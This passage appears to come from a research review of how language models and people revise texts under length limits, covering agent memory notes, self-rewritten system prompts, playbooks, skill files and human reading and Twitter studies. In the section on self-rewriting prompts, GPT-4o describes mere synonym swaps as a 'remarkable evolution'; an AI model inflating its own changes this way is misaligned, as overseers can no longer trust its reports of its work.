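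*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports deletion more generally. It reports tests in which agents had to replace old information as their surroundings changed, and concludes that retaining information is not enough for such tasks. These agents did not write notes in ordinary language, so the result transfers only loosely to text revision. But a text can have the same problem when a revision adds a new figure without removing the old one.

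### Editing a list of notes over ten nights

An agent can edit individual notes, a middle option between rewriting its whole memory and deleting nothing. Zou (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 in *Can an LLM dream?*, which studied whether distorted memories help an agent generalise, as one theory of dreaming predicts.

The agent went through ten simulated days of chat conversations, with about 130,000 tokens per day. Every night it read the day's transcript and its existing notes, then returned a list of changes, which could add a note, rewrite one or merge several. Any note it did not mention stayed unchanged. The limit on the notes rose from 19,500 tokens after the first night to 117,000 after the tenth, about 9 per cent of all the conversation up to then.

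Zou let the model influence what a program deleted to enforce the limit. Each note had a one-line summary, a set of details and an importance score from 1 to 5 that the model assigned. If the notes were too long, the program removed details from the least important notes first, starting with the one the model had left unchanged for longest. It deleted a whole note only after reducing every note to its summary.

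After the tenth night, the agent answered 76 per cent of questions about the conversations correctly. When the memory instead held only the latest turns that fitted under the same size limit, it answered 14 per cent correctly. For questions that required facts from more than one conversation, the figures were 71 per cent and zero. Since the limit was the same, the difference must come from what the memories contained. A model that chooses and condenses material can make far better use of a fixed space than a rule that keeps only the latest turns.

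Recall also did not decline with the age of the facts, staying between 59 and 89 per cent for facts one to ten nights old. A constant loss at every rewrite would have made it decline. Leaving unmentioned notes alone probably explains much of the difference from the overwrite agents, which had to reproduce every fact at each step to keep it. The experiment had no control group that rewrote the whole memory, so this explanation is untested.

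Claude could also keep obvious rubbish out of its memory, but not plausible errors. In some runs, Zou corrupted 40 per cent of the conversation turns with text from *Moby-Dick*. Final recall was still 76 per cent, and the one such memory that Zou inspected contained none of the novel's text. When Zou instead changed details in 40 per cent of turns to believable but wrong ones, recall fell to 60 per cent. Claude stored false details as facts, even when another turn contained the correct version.

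The experiment is a less demanding test of trading old notes for new ones than it sounds, because the limit rose by at least 8,000 tokens every night, which left some space for new material. With uncorrupted transcripts, the program removed only about 52 details over ten nights and never deleted a whole note. The model did most of its selecting when it decided what to record from each new day. A limit that stayed at 19,500 tokens would have forced the model to choose between old and new notes far more often.

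The study also covers only one model and three conversation histories, with 84 answerable questions each. Keeping the latest turns is a weak baseline, and Zou did not compare the edited notes with an append-only memory or one of unlimited size. The result shows that selecting what to keep helps a great deal when memory is limited, but not how much the limit itself reduced performance.

### Returning to the source

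The model could not have predicted that it would need Bill Murray's name, so better notes would not have solved the problem. The only remedies are to store more than seems necessary or to reread the text. *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach.

Their agent reads the document once, taking notes as MemAgent does, and then checks whether the notes are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes a more specific question and reads the document again with a fresh set of temporary notes. It adds the answer to its main notes, discards the temporary ones and repeats the check, with at most three rereadings. In the *Adventure Time* case, the first reading would establish that Doyle-Murray was the guest star, and the agent could then reread the document to find his younger brother.

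Ji and colleagues tested this on questions that require several linked facts. The table gives the percentages that a 4B model answered correctly. The averages cover eight document lengths from 8,000 tokens to a million:

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Average | Runtime relative to MemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 68.0 | 39.1 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 1 |
| MemReread | 70.3 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 58.4 | 3 to 4 |
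| MemReread-Flash | 69.5 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 53.1 | 1.4 |

MemReread-Flash rereads only the eighth of the document that best matches the new question, keeping the chosen chunks in their original order. It retains a little over 60 per cent of the average gain with a small part of the extra computation.

MemAgent did much worse here than in its own evaluation. Its accuracy fell by almost 29 points between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, then stayed about the same up to a million, even though the number of rewrites rose from about 13 to more than 200. A constant loss at each rewrite would have caused a further fall. The results fit better with a mixture, in which the agent keeps obviously relevant facts almost indefinitely but discards others at once because their relevance is not yet clear. However, with only 128 questions at each length, small changes could be due to chance.

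Rereading might help simply because the agent sees the text more often. To check this, Ji and colleagues had the agent read four copies of the document in a row, without writing new questions. It averaged 54.4 per cent, compared with 58.4 for the full method and 44.6 for MemAgent. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having another chance to notice a fact, with the specific questions adding a smaller amount. This division is approximate because the agents' training also differed.

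The gain from rereading also depends on the model and the questions. On HotpotQA, the collection that supplied the training questions, rereading raised the 4B model's average from 47.5 to 53.0 per cent, but a 1.7B model's only from 27.8 to 28.4. A model still has to recognise what is missing and ask for it. Rachel's disappearance and the false note about the cleared field might not have prompted the agent to look again, because the notes appeared complete in both cases.

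## Prompts, instructions and memory files that models rewrite repeatedly

Most of the agents' notes served a single task, but models also revise texts that guide their behaviour on many later tasks. These include system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before each conversation), skill files that explain how to do one kind of work, and playbooks of lessons from earlier attempts. Researchers can test such a text more directly than a summary, by running the model on the same tasks with the old and new versions.

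### Steady length, changing words

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, with no length budget. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tried it out in conversations. It then adopted the draft, wrote another or declared that it had finished. In one variant of the experiment, Stroganov told each model to create a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant.

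GPT-4o almost never signalled that it had finished. Stroganov let one run continue to 101 versions, and the model was still revising at the end. The prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each version were new.

Versions 49 and 50 have the same eight sections in the same order, and differ mostly in their adjectives. In the labels and descriptions, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded", "Adaptive" became "Dynamic" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". In its justification for the new version, GPT-4o called it a "remarkable evolution" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation.

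To check whether such revisions changed the model's behaviour, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated one answer to each with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Stroganov counted a preference only if the same answer won both times.

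| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's preference flipped with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. Stroganov concludes that the rewriting did not meaningfully change the answers. But a judge with a strong habit of choosing the first answer would produce the same result, so a better judge than GPT-4o might have found differences.

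GPT-5.1 is the more interesting case for a length budget, because its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400 over 20 versions. The judge often preferred the old prompt's answers because they were more concise and focused. But a split of 8 to 3 or wider would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time if neither version were better. GPT-5.1's first prompt also lost both comparisons with no prompt at all, so its prompts were already doing harm before they grew.

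Claude Opus 4.5 largely avoided the problem by rarely changing its prompt. Across all its runs it rejected 71.6 per cent of its drafts, compared with 3.6 per cent for GPT-4o, and when told to improve itself it stopped after one or two versions. It also tested two versions of a prompt on the same question 13 times in these runs, which GPT-4o never did. A length cap would not have affected GPT-4o's long run, since the prompts weren't growing. A rule that a new version must beat the old one on some test would probably have ended that run early.

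### Text that stops changing

The abstracts that Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 polish settled differently, because the wording itself stopped changing. At temperature 0, the least random setting, all 50 abstracts eventually came back from a round unchanged, which first happened after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 did, after an average of 4.7 rounds.

A text that goes unchanged in one round may still change in a later one. In the tenth round, GPT-5.5 still altered 4 of the abstracts at temperature 0 and 22 at the default temperature, though usually only slightly. Wu and colleagues therefore also use a looser test of stability, which a text passes if two rounds in a row each change its characters by less than 2 per cent and its word count by less than 3 per cent. All the abstracts passed, but the test would still allow a loop to delete an important qualification,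 such as "on two of five datasets", from an abstract of 1,400 characters and 200 words.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth every time and gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. This is some evidence that the polishing did no serious damage. But the sample is small, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether Gemini would detect a missing qualification.

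A steady word count can therefore hide very different histories:

| What the revision did | Wording | Rules or facts | Results on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same | Same |
| Replaced synonyms | Different | Same | Same |
| Made a trade | Different | Different | Better |
| Made a harmful exchange | Different | Different | Worse |

Measuring how many words two versions share usually separates the first row from the others, but it can miss small edits. When Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list in its prompt, the overlap with the previous version was still 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the measure ignores where and how often a word occurs. As with summaries, listing each version's content reveals an exchange. For prompts, testing both versions on the same tasks can also show whether the exchange was a trade. From the available evidence, GPT-4o's 50th prompt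 appears only to replace words with synonyms.

### A playbook that collapsed in one rewrite

A text can also grow for many rounds and then lose almost everything at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model keeps a file of useful strategies and rewrites the whole file as it works through its tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent does everyday jobs such as splitting a bill.

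| | Length of playbook (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 0 | 63.7 |
| After step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| After step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |

A single rewrite cut the playbook to 1/150 of its length. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and attribute it to rewriting the whole text, not to a length limit. It is an extreme case of rewriting loss. The model also did worse with the short playbook than with no playbook. This could be chance, or the remaining text may have been misleading without the rest.

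Zhang and colleagues give one example and don't say how often such collapses happen. On the full AppWorld test, Dynamic Cheatsheet still raised the agent's average score from 42.4 to 51.9, so either collapses are rare or the system can recover from them.

Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It stores the playbook as a list of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful. An update works as follows:

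1. The model attempts a task with the playbook and notes which entries helped or misled it.
2. In a second role, it reads the attempt and works out what there is to learn.
3. In a third role, it writes only the new entries.
4. An ordinary program adds these to the list and updates the counts. It can also remove entries that nearly repeat each other.

As in Zou's experiment, the model never has to copy old entries. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with a version that lacked these itemised edits. On the standard AppWorld tasks, the agent's average score was 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 with the version that lacked itemised edits, and 70.3 with full ACE. The edits account for 13.4 of the 17 points that ACE gained, though the comparison covers only one model and one set of tasks.

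This fits what Savadikar and colleagues found for agents on websites, where a model that added notes lost less than one that replaced them. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a playbook should be long and comprehensive, because models can pick out the relevant parts themselves. Later work gives less support to that claim.

### Lessons that survive and do harm

ACE can preserve bad lessons as well as good ones, and its own results already showed this risk. In a test of labelling numbers in financial documents, the model scored 70.7 per cent without a playbook. With ACE, it scored 76.7 per cent when it had correct answers to learn from, but 67.3 per cent when it learned during the test without seeing them.

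Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested this more thoroughly with three newer open models. They ran a version of ACE that never removed lessons in eleven combinations of model, task and feedback. The first playbook helped in five combinations, made little difference in two and did harm in four. In the worst run, success was 69.6 points lower than without a playbook.

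Itemised edits prevent a collapse, but they don't make a playbook reliable. Even the order of the training tasks could decide the result. One model solved 78.4 per cent of its AppWorld tasks without a playbook. With three playbooks that it wrote from the same training tasks in different orders, it scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. Dynamic Cheatsheet was also unstable. One playbook raised a model's score on a shopping task by 13.2 points, and another lowered it by 14.0.

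To remedy this, Pham and colleagues imposed a budget, cutting playbooks to 40 per cent of their tokens and using the model's own "helpful" and "harmful" tags to choose which lessons to keep. The shortened playbook still did harm in three of the four combinations where the first one had.

One harmful lesson told the agent always to supply a written answer when it reported a task as complete. Many AppWorld tasks ask the agent to do something and expect no answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0 per cent of such tasks, compared with 37.5 per cent without such rules. The model had nevertheless tagged the lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had evidence that it had followed the rule, but no run of the same task without the rule for comparison.

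Pham and colleagues' alternative is to measure what the lessons are worth. They sort a playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and run the agent on practice tasks, with a coin toss deciding whether each block appears. If $y$ is the agent's success on a task, the estimated effect of block $j$ is

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid j \text{ included}] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid j \text{ left out}].$$

Suppose the agent succeeds on 60 per cent of practice tasks when a block is present and 52 per cent when it is absent. The block's effect is then +8 percentage points, averaged over many combinations of other blocks. A program adds the lessons from blocks with positive effects, best first, and skips any lesson that would push the total over a token budget. It tests the result on fresh practice tasks against the whole playbook and no playbook, repeats this for several playbooks, and uses whichever option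 scores best.

This is very close to the greedy rule for filling a knapsack, except that the program ranks blocks by their total effect instead of their effect per token. Pham and colleagues explain that dividing an uncertain estimate by a small number of tokens would exaggerate its error, so a short block could rank first by luck.

Averaged over all models and tasks, including those with Dynamic Cheatsheet, the agents' success was as follows:

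| What the agent received | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the agent itself | 53.8 |
| Lessons chosen by measured effect | 66.9 |

The models had already written lessons worth keeping but could not identify which ones. The improvement can't be attributed to the budget, because the method also chose among several playbooks and could reject all of them. Still, the result suggests that a reviser with a strict limit and no way to measure value may just keep the rules that sound careful.

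### How close researchers have come to testing a length cap

The most direct test would be to run the same loop on the same tasks with and without an enforced length cap. Nobody appears to have published such a test for prompts, playbooks or skill files, but several experiments vary something similar.

Zhang and colleagues varied the length at which ACE starts to merge and remove entries in its playbook. Accuracy on the financial labelling test was 78.6 per cent with a limit of 10,000 tokens, 78.4 with 50,000 and 78.3 with 100,000, so the smallest limit did no measurable harm. However, they don't say how often the playbook reached each limit. If it stayed below 10,000 tokens, the three runs differed only by chance.

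*CarryOn* (2026) tests a very small written record of an agent's progress. With limits of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, the agent completed 130, 134 and 131 AppWorld tasks. The limit clearly did apply, since a program had to cut the 64-token record more often than the larger ones, yet the agent completed at most four fewer tasks with it. The system also kept the exact results of earlier actions elsewhere and selected from them at each step, so a detail missing from the record wasn't necessarily lost. This supports a tight limit on a working summary when the originals remain available, as they did for the agents that could reread their documents.

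Another approach limits how much a model may change in one round. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, had one model revise a skill file for another by adding, deleting or replacing passages. By default, it could make at most four edits per round, falling to two in later rounds. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher on a separate set of tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5 on trivia questions, spreadsheets and mathematics:

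| Setting | Trivia | Spreadsheets | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most four edits | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No limit on edits | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| At most four edits, listed in a separate comparison | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |

The edit limit seems to have helped a little on the first two tasks. On mathematics, the two results with a limit of four differ from each other by more than the limit's apparent benefit. With a limit of 16, the scores were 86.8, 78.2 and 65.3, so the exact limit doesn't seem to matter much.

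A limit on edits does not limit length. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that one edit can replace a large block of text and that many small additions can add up. A model could obey SkillOpt's rule and still add four paragraphs in every round.

The skill files nevertheless stayed between about 300 and 2,000 tokens. Only one to four rounds of edits passed the test on separate tasks, which probably did more to keep the files short than the limit on edits. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for prompts that help GPT-5 write programs. Its method proposes complete new prompts, the practice that Zhang and colleagues blame for context collapse. It runs the old and new prompts on the same problems, subtracts the number of newly broken answers from the number of newly correct ones, and adopts the new prompt only if the average gain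 exceeds a margin. It also keeps accepted prompts from earlier rounds in case a later one turns out to be worse.

The resulting prompts stayed compact and raised the share of problems solved by 7.6 percentage points over the starting prompt, the best result among the methods that Lu and colleagues compared for learning a prompt in advance, which included ACE. Full rewriting can therefore work if a program can reject bad versions. In both studies the test also discouraged adding text, since a new paragraph that improves nothing gives no reason to adopt the new version. Such a test requires tasks with checkable answers, which most prose revision lacks.

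Skill files in ordinary use may have more to cut. In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 55,315 publicly available skills and classified over 60 per cent of the text in their main sections as non-actionable, meaning that it doesn't tell the agent what to do. A cap could remove much of this text before it affected any instruction. Some of it may be useful background, though, and their method moves supplementary material into files that the agent can open when needed. They also found that 26.4 per cent of skills lacked the short description that helps an agent decide when to use them, so a file that needs cutting may also need an addition.

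Caching makes cost a weaker reason to cap a playbook's length. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, the provider could reuse its stored processing of 91.8 per cent of the input, which cut the input bill by 82.6 per cent. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) calculates that corrective examples from 101 failed tasks would take up about 362,000 tokens, in a model that can read 262,144. At that rate, the model would run out of room after about 73 failures. Short rules would take longer to fill the space than full examples, but a playbook that only grows will eventually reach the model's limit, even if its designer sets no cap.

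### Memory limits in deployed agents

Developers of deployed agents have to decide what happens when the memory is full. Letta, a framework for building agents with long-term memory, divides the memory into blocks and gives each one a character limit. Hermes Agent refuses new entries when its memory file is full, until the agent has consolidated the existing ones. This enforced budget avoids the kind of cut that made MemAgent lose the word "Mumbai".

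However, refusing a new entry when the file is full doesn't ensure that the agent will make room without losing useful information. Suppose a full memory file contains "ask before sending any email" and "keep emails under 100 words", and the agent wants to add a colleague's new address. It could make room by merging the two rules into "user has preferences about emails". The file would be within its limit and would still mention the user's email preferences, but the agent could no longer follow either rule.

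*LOCA-bench* (2026) describes and reimplements several of Anthropic's techniques for managing an agent's context, the text that the model can currently read. One removes material according to fixed rules. Another shows the model how much room remains after each tool call, which resembles a requested budget. A third lets the agent create, read, update and delete files outside the context. The agent can then recover a fact after the conversation no longer fits in the context, provided that it saved the fact and looks for it.

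When a coding agent's context is full, the model commonly summarises the conversation automatically, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the older messages. The summary is an overwrite memory, and it can contain the user's instructions as well as a record of the work. An instruction given once at the start may be ten words in a conversation of many thousands. The summariser has to identify it as still applying, even if the agent hasn't needed it for hours.

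In February 2026, a user reported that an email agent had lost an instruction in this way. Such a report can show what the user asked for and what the agent did, but blaming the summary requires an inference, because an agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context. Confirming the cause would require finding the instruction in the original conversation, checking that it was missing from the summary, and ideally rerunning the agent with the instruction restored. We also can't tell from a single case how often summarising has this effect.

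A developer can reduce the risk by storing standing instructions separately and inserting them word for word after every summary, so the model never rewrites them. SkillOpt similarly protects part of its skill file by preventing ordinary edits from overwriting guidance derived from comparing longer periods of training. When Yang and colleagues removed both this guidance and the revising model's notes on which edits had worked, the spreadsheet score fell from 77.5 to 55.0. Removing only the notes lowered it to 75.7, so most of the loss seems to come from the missing guidance. The scores on trivia and mathematics fell by less than two points. The experiment doesn't separate the value of the guidance from the value of protecting it, which would require a version that kept the same text but let ordinary edits change it.

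## Studies of human readers and writers under a length limit

An agent's notes and prompts only have to work, but summaries, reports and articles also have to be readable to people. Fitting more into the same number of words can make a text harder to follow, even if every fact in it is right. GPT-4 rated its Chain of Density summaries as less coherent as they became denser, but neither its ratings nor the annotators' votes measure how long people took to read the summaries or how much they understood. Psychologists have studied reading time and memory directly, mostly with short texts. Research on Twitter, which limited posts to 140 characters until 2017, shows what people cut to meet a limit and whether others like the result.

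### Reading time and the number of ideas

Psychologists count the ideas in a text as propositions, the smallest units of meaning that can be true or false. *Task Demands and Sentence Reading Comprehension among Healthy Older Adults* gives two eight-word sentences, "It is the dog that bites the horse" and "The dog that bites the horse is big". The first contains one proposition, and the second adds another about the dog's size, so someone checking the second against a picture has to remember and compare more. Propositional density is the number of propositions divided by the number of words, which is 0.125 for the first sentence and 0.25 for the second.

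Propositional density does not always rise and fall with entity density. *Propositional density*, a paper on ageing and cognitive impairment, counts two propositions in "John loves Mary deeply", because the depth of John's love is a separate idea. The sentence has two named entities with or without "deeply". A reviser that replaces a qualification with a name can therefore raise entity density without giving the reader more ideas to process.

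The classic experiment is *Reading Rate and Retention as a Function of the Number of Propositions in the Base Structure of Sentences*, which Walter Kintsch and Janice Keenan published in 1973. Participants read sentences of about 16 words that contained between four and nine propositions, then wrote down what they remembered. Each extra proposition added about one second to the reading time. When Kintsch and Keenan counted only the propositions that people recalled, each added about 1.5 seconds. People also remembered a sentence's main propositions better than those that depended on them. So if a reviser keeps adding small details, readers are likely to forget those first.

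Readers can still learn efficiently from a denser sentence. If a sentence with four propositions takes 10 seconds to read and one with nine takes 15, the time per proposition falls from 2.5 seconds to 1.7. The reader benefits if all nine propositions are useful, but loses five seconds if only the first four are.

Later work suggests that the number of different concepts matters too. Hirsch Atlas' *PoC (1977) — Chapter 4*, an outline of a book chapter on writing, states that this number determines reading speed and recall when length and the number of propositions are constant. Four facts about one racing driver should therefore be easier to read than one fact about each of four drivers. The final Grand Prix summary added four other drivers, so it probably became harder to read for both reasons.

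A recent experiment controlled the wording more tightly. Matar, Morcillo Ortega and Carreiras, in *Reading comprehension involves adding simple and composite discourse referents* (2025), analysed the reading times of 43 people for short stories of five sentences. In one story, the fourth sentence described a sculpture made from one of the following:

- "steel wool and sponges", which introduces two things
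- "wool, sponges and steel", which introduces three
- "sponges of steel wool", which introduces two things and combines them into one object

All three versions had the same number of words. People took longer to read the version with three things than the one with two, even after adjustments for grammar and word predictability. The difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in reading times.

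The combined object also took longer, by a similar amount. When a reviser merges sentences to save space, the reader likewise has to work out how the parts fit together, even if the merged sentence contains no new names.

The extra time appeared only on the sentence that introduced the additional material, and people read the next sentence at normal speed. But in a dense summary the next sentence usually introduces more things, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effort builds up. It also doesn't show whether density made people misunderstand the stories. Matar and colleagues wrote questions whose answers were the same in every version, and excluded reading times where the answer was incorrect.

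### When the reader has to supply the links

Words such as "because" and "therefore" are easy to cut when a reviser needs room, but they show how facts relate. The Mill Street paragraph mentions the street's closure and then the rise in traffic on neighbouring roads. Adding "because drivers avoided the closed street" would make the connection explicit but take six words. A resident doesn't need the explanation, but someone who has never visited the town may wonder whether traffic rose for another reason.

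James Voss and Laurie Ney Silfies tested this kind of difference with history texts in 1996. According to a summary by THEN/HiER, a Canadian network for history education, they compared a text that spelled out causes with a shorter one that did not. How much people learned from the longer text depended on their reading skill, not on what they already knew about the subject. With the shorter text, prior knowledge mattered and reading skill did not, because general reading skill couldn't make up for causal links that were missing from both the text and the reader's memory.

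In *Learning from Texts*, Danielle McNamara and Walter Kintsch reported that leaving out links between ideas can help some readers. Readers with little background knowledge did better with the more explicit text, while knowledgeable readers did better on some questions after reading the less explicit one. The usual explanation is that knowledgeable readers think harder when they have to fill the gaps themselves. A reviser that cuts links to save words may therefore improve a text for specialists and make it much worse for beginners.

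The results don't give a general rule for how dense a text should be. Follmer and colleagues (2021) write that the role of content density in how people process explanatory text "remains unclear".

Readers' background knowledge also mattered in *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024), which tested human-written and language-model summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. In the first study, a science writer wrote one version for high school students and another for college-educated adults, and took sentences from the paper for the most complex version. Readers who knew least about the topic rated the simplest version 1.49 points easier than the most complex one on a five-point scale, and were 1.16 points more confident that they understood it. The most knowledgeable readers' ratings did not differ significantly between these versions.

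Readers who knew the topic well skipped more sections in the simple summaries. Each summary had five sections that readers could open, and those who rated their familiarity at 4 out of 5 left 0.68 more sections closed in the simplest version than in the most complex. This result is uncertain because only 26 of the study's 597 familiarity ratings were that high. Across all three studies, readers skipped the section on a paper's limitations most often, so they can miss an important qualification even when the text includes it.

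The studies of model-written summaries show why a fixed length can interfere with clarity. In the second study, GPT-3 could leave out information, and its simplest summaries averaged 259 words. In the third, the instructions were meant to make a later model explain details instead of removing them, and its simplest summaries averaged 1,005 words, compared with 483 for the text taken from the original papers. August and colleagues found that the longer explanations could help people who knew little about a topic, but not those who knew more.

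Participants rated their own understanding but weren't tested on it, so the results show which summaries felt clear, not which ones people understood. The versions also differed in length, vocabulary and content, so the effect of density can't be isolated from the ratings.

### How people fitted tweets into 140 characters

Twitter enforced its 140-character limit by blocking longer tweets. *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (2020) reports that 9 per cent of English tweets had exactly 140 characters before the company doubled the limit on 7 November 2017. Many people had evidently trimmed their tweets to fit.

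Gligorić, Anderson and West (2018), in *How Constraints Affect Content*, used the change to study what this trimming involved. They compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from before and after the change. Tweets of that length had been at the limit before the change, but had plenty of spare room afterwards. Gligorić and her co-authors matched about 12,000 pairs of tweets by user, so that differences between people would not distort the results. As a control, they compared tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which the old limit should not have affected. The table gives the average number of each feature per tweet:

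| Feature | 136–140 characters, before | 136–140 characters, after | 91–100 characters, before | 91–100 characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "&" | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| "and" | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "the" | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Contractions such as "I'll" | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The first four rows are good evidence that people compressed their wording to meet the limit. They used more abbreviations, wrote "&" instead of "and", and left out "the". None of these features changed in the control tweets. Gligorić and colleagues also attribute the extra contractions to the limit. But contractions became rarer by about the same amount in the shorter tweets, so something else probably caused at least part of that change.

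The share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs hardly differed, at 56.45 per cent before the change and 56.39 per cent after. These figures don't show that people kept all their content. Someone who wanted to make three points may have made only two to fit the limit, and the longer tweet they would otherwise have written isn't available for comparison.

The limit's effect on popularity was small and inconsistent. When Gligorić and her co-authors matched tweets by user, 21.61 per cent of those written at the limit received at least one retweet, compared with 20.38 per cent of similar tweets after the change, a relative advantage of 6.0 per cent. But the control tweets also did 2.0 per cent better before the change. When they matched tweets by hashtag instead, those written at the limit did 3.9 per cent worse. The share that received a "favourite", Twitter's version of a like, was almost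 the same in both comparisons.

Some writers still trimmed their tweets under the larger limit. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022) found that tweets also clustered at around 280 characters, though much less strongly than at the old limit. Some writers seem to fill the new space, so raising a limit may postpone the need to choose what to cut.

### Shortening the same tweet to eight lengths

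In a later experiment, described in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019) chose 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters. They paid people online to shorten each one to eight lengths, from about 213 characters down to about 38, without removing important information. A program rejected any version outside the target range. Each shortened tweet could then be compared with its original.

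Editing can improve a tweet without shortening it much, for example by fixing a typo. The experiment therefore included a baseline version only one to five characters shorter than the original. Other participants saw each edited version beside the original and voted for the one they thought would get more retweets, casting 27,000 votes in total.

By majority vote, the baseline version beat the original for 65 per cent of the tweets. The shortened versions did best when people cut 10 to 20 per cent, and they continued to outperform the baseline up to a cut of 30 to 40 per cent, which left about 165 characters. This is fairly good evidence that a moderate limit can improve the writing of ordinary Twitter users, at least as others judge it.

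The paper also reports that every tweet had at least one edited version that most judges preferred to the original. This is weaker evidence that editing helps, because each tweet had nine edited versions, and at least one of the nine would usually win a majority by chance even if editing made no difference.

People may make useful cuts even without a limit. When the researchers asked other people to improve some of the tweets for retweeting, without setting a target length, the editors usually shortened the tweets, by a median of 16 per cent. In the summary experiment by Uhler and colleagues, by contrast, asking people to "improve" the text led more of them to lengthen it. A tweet written in a hurry may have more obviously unnecessary words than a newspaper summary, and the goal of getting retweets may favour short texts.

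### What the shorter tweets left out

When people shortened tweets, they were most likely to cut articles, adverbs, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs such as "have", and most likely to keep other verbs and negations such as "not". They also replaced specific phrases with general ones, such as "opinions expressed" with "they say". They kept 64 per cent of words for negative emotions and 54 per cent of words for positive ones, so shortening a tweet could make it sound more negative even though nobody had asked for that.

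Of 23 versions that dropped "therefore", 17 did better than the median version of the same length, as did all 11 that dropped "few". Versions that dropped a question mark, exclamation mark or hashtag usually did worse. The researchers assigned the target lengths at random, but not these edits, so they treat the pattern as suggestive.

Judges liked tweets without "therefore", even though the history texts showed that missing causal links can harm understanding. The judges saw both versions together, so they may have got the connection from the original. People who read a revised text rarely have the earlier version beside it.

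To check that a shortened tweet kept its meaning, the researchers wrote three two-choice questions about the original. Another participant had to answer all three correctly from the shortened tweet alone. If any answer was wrong, someone else shortened the tweet again. The researchers waived this requirement only for the shortest versions.

One tweet shows how much could slip through. Its author describes how sharing a secret started the healing, says that addiction is "not always easy", and recommends watching *Buffy* in moments of weakness. The table compares the votes for each version with two of the original points:

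| Length compared with the original | Judges who preferred it (%) | Sharing the secret started the healing | How easy addiction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46 | Yes | "Not always easy" |
| 80–90% | 75 | Yes | "Never easy" |
| 70–80% | 69 | Yes | "Not always easy" |
| 60–70% | 72 | Yes | Doesn't mention addiction |
| 50–60% | 63 | Yes | "Rarely easy" |
| 40–50% | 39 | No | "Not always easy" |
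| 30–40% | 54 | Now "admitting addiction" | No |

The most popular version changed "not always easy" to "never easy", a stronger claim. The version at 40 to 50 per cent of the original length doesn't mention the secret or the healing, yet it passed the check, which included a question about when the healing began, so the participant must have guessed. Someone who guesses all three answers has a one in eight chance of passing, and tweets that failed got further attempts. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that guessing was possible and that the questions may not have covered everything.

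The votes don't show whether these losses mattered, because judges predicted popularity, not usefulness. In a pilot study, people who preferred a short version mentioned its clarity and directness, while those who preferred the original said it was more informative and complete. The preference for short tweets was strongest among judges who visited social media daily and weakest among those who read books daily.

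### From sentences and tweets to revised summaries

Denser summaries probably take people longer to read, but how much longer is hard to estimate. The fifth Chain of Density summaries had 5.7 more entities on average than the first, in the same 72 tokens. If each extra entity added one proposition, and each proposition took an extra second to read, the fifth summary would take almost six seconds longer. At 240 words per minute, 72 words take 18 seconds, so this would be an increase of about a third. The true increase is probably smaller, because the padded first summaries also contained ideas, even if they weren't useful ones, and Kintsch and Keenan's participants were reading to remember, which is slower than ordinary reading.

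A length limit could also harm summaries more than tweets. A tweet usually makes one or two points, and the reader can often guess the context. A summary of an unfamiliar event has to introduce people and places and explain how they are connected. Cutting "therefore" from a tweet may do no harm, but a summary can confuse readers if it loses the sentence that explains what TV5Monde is.

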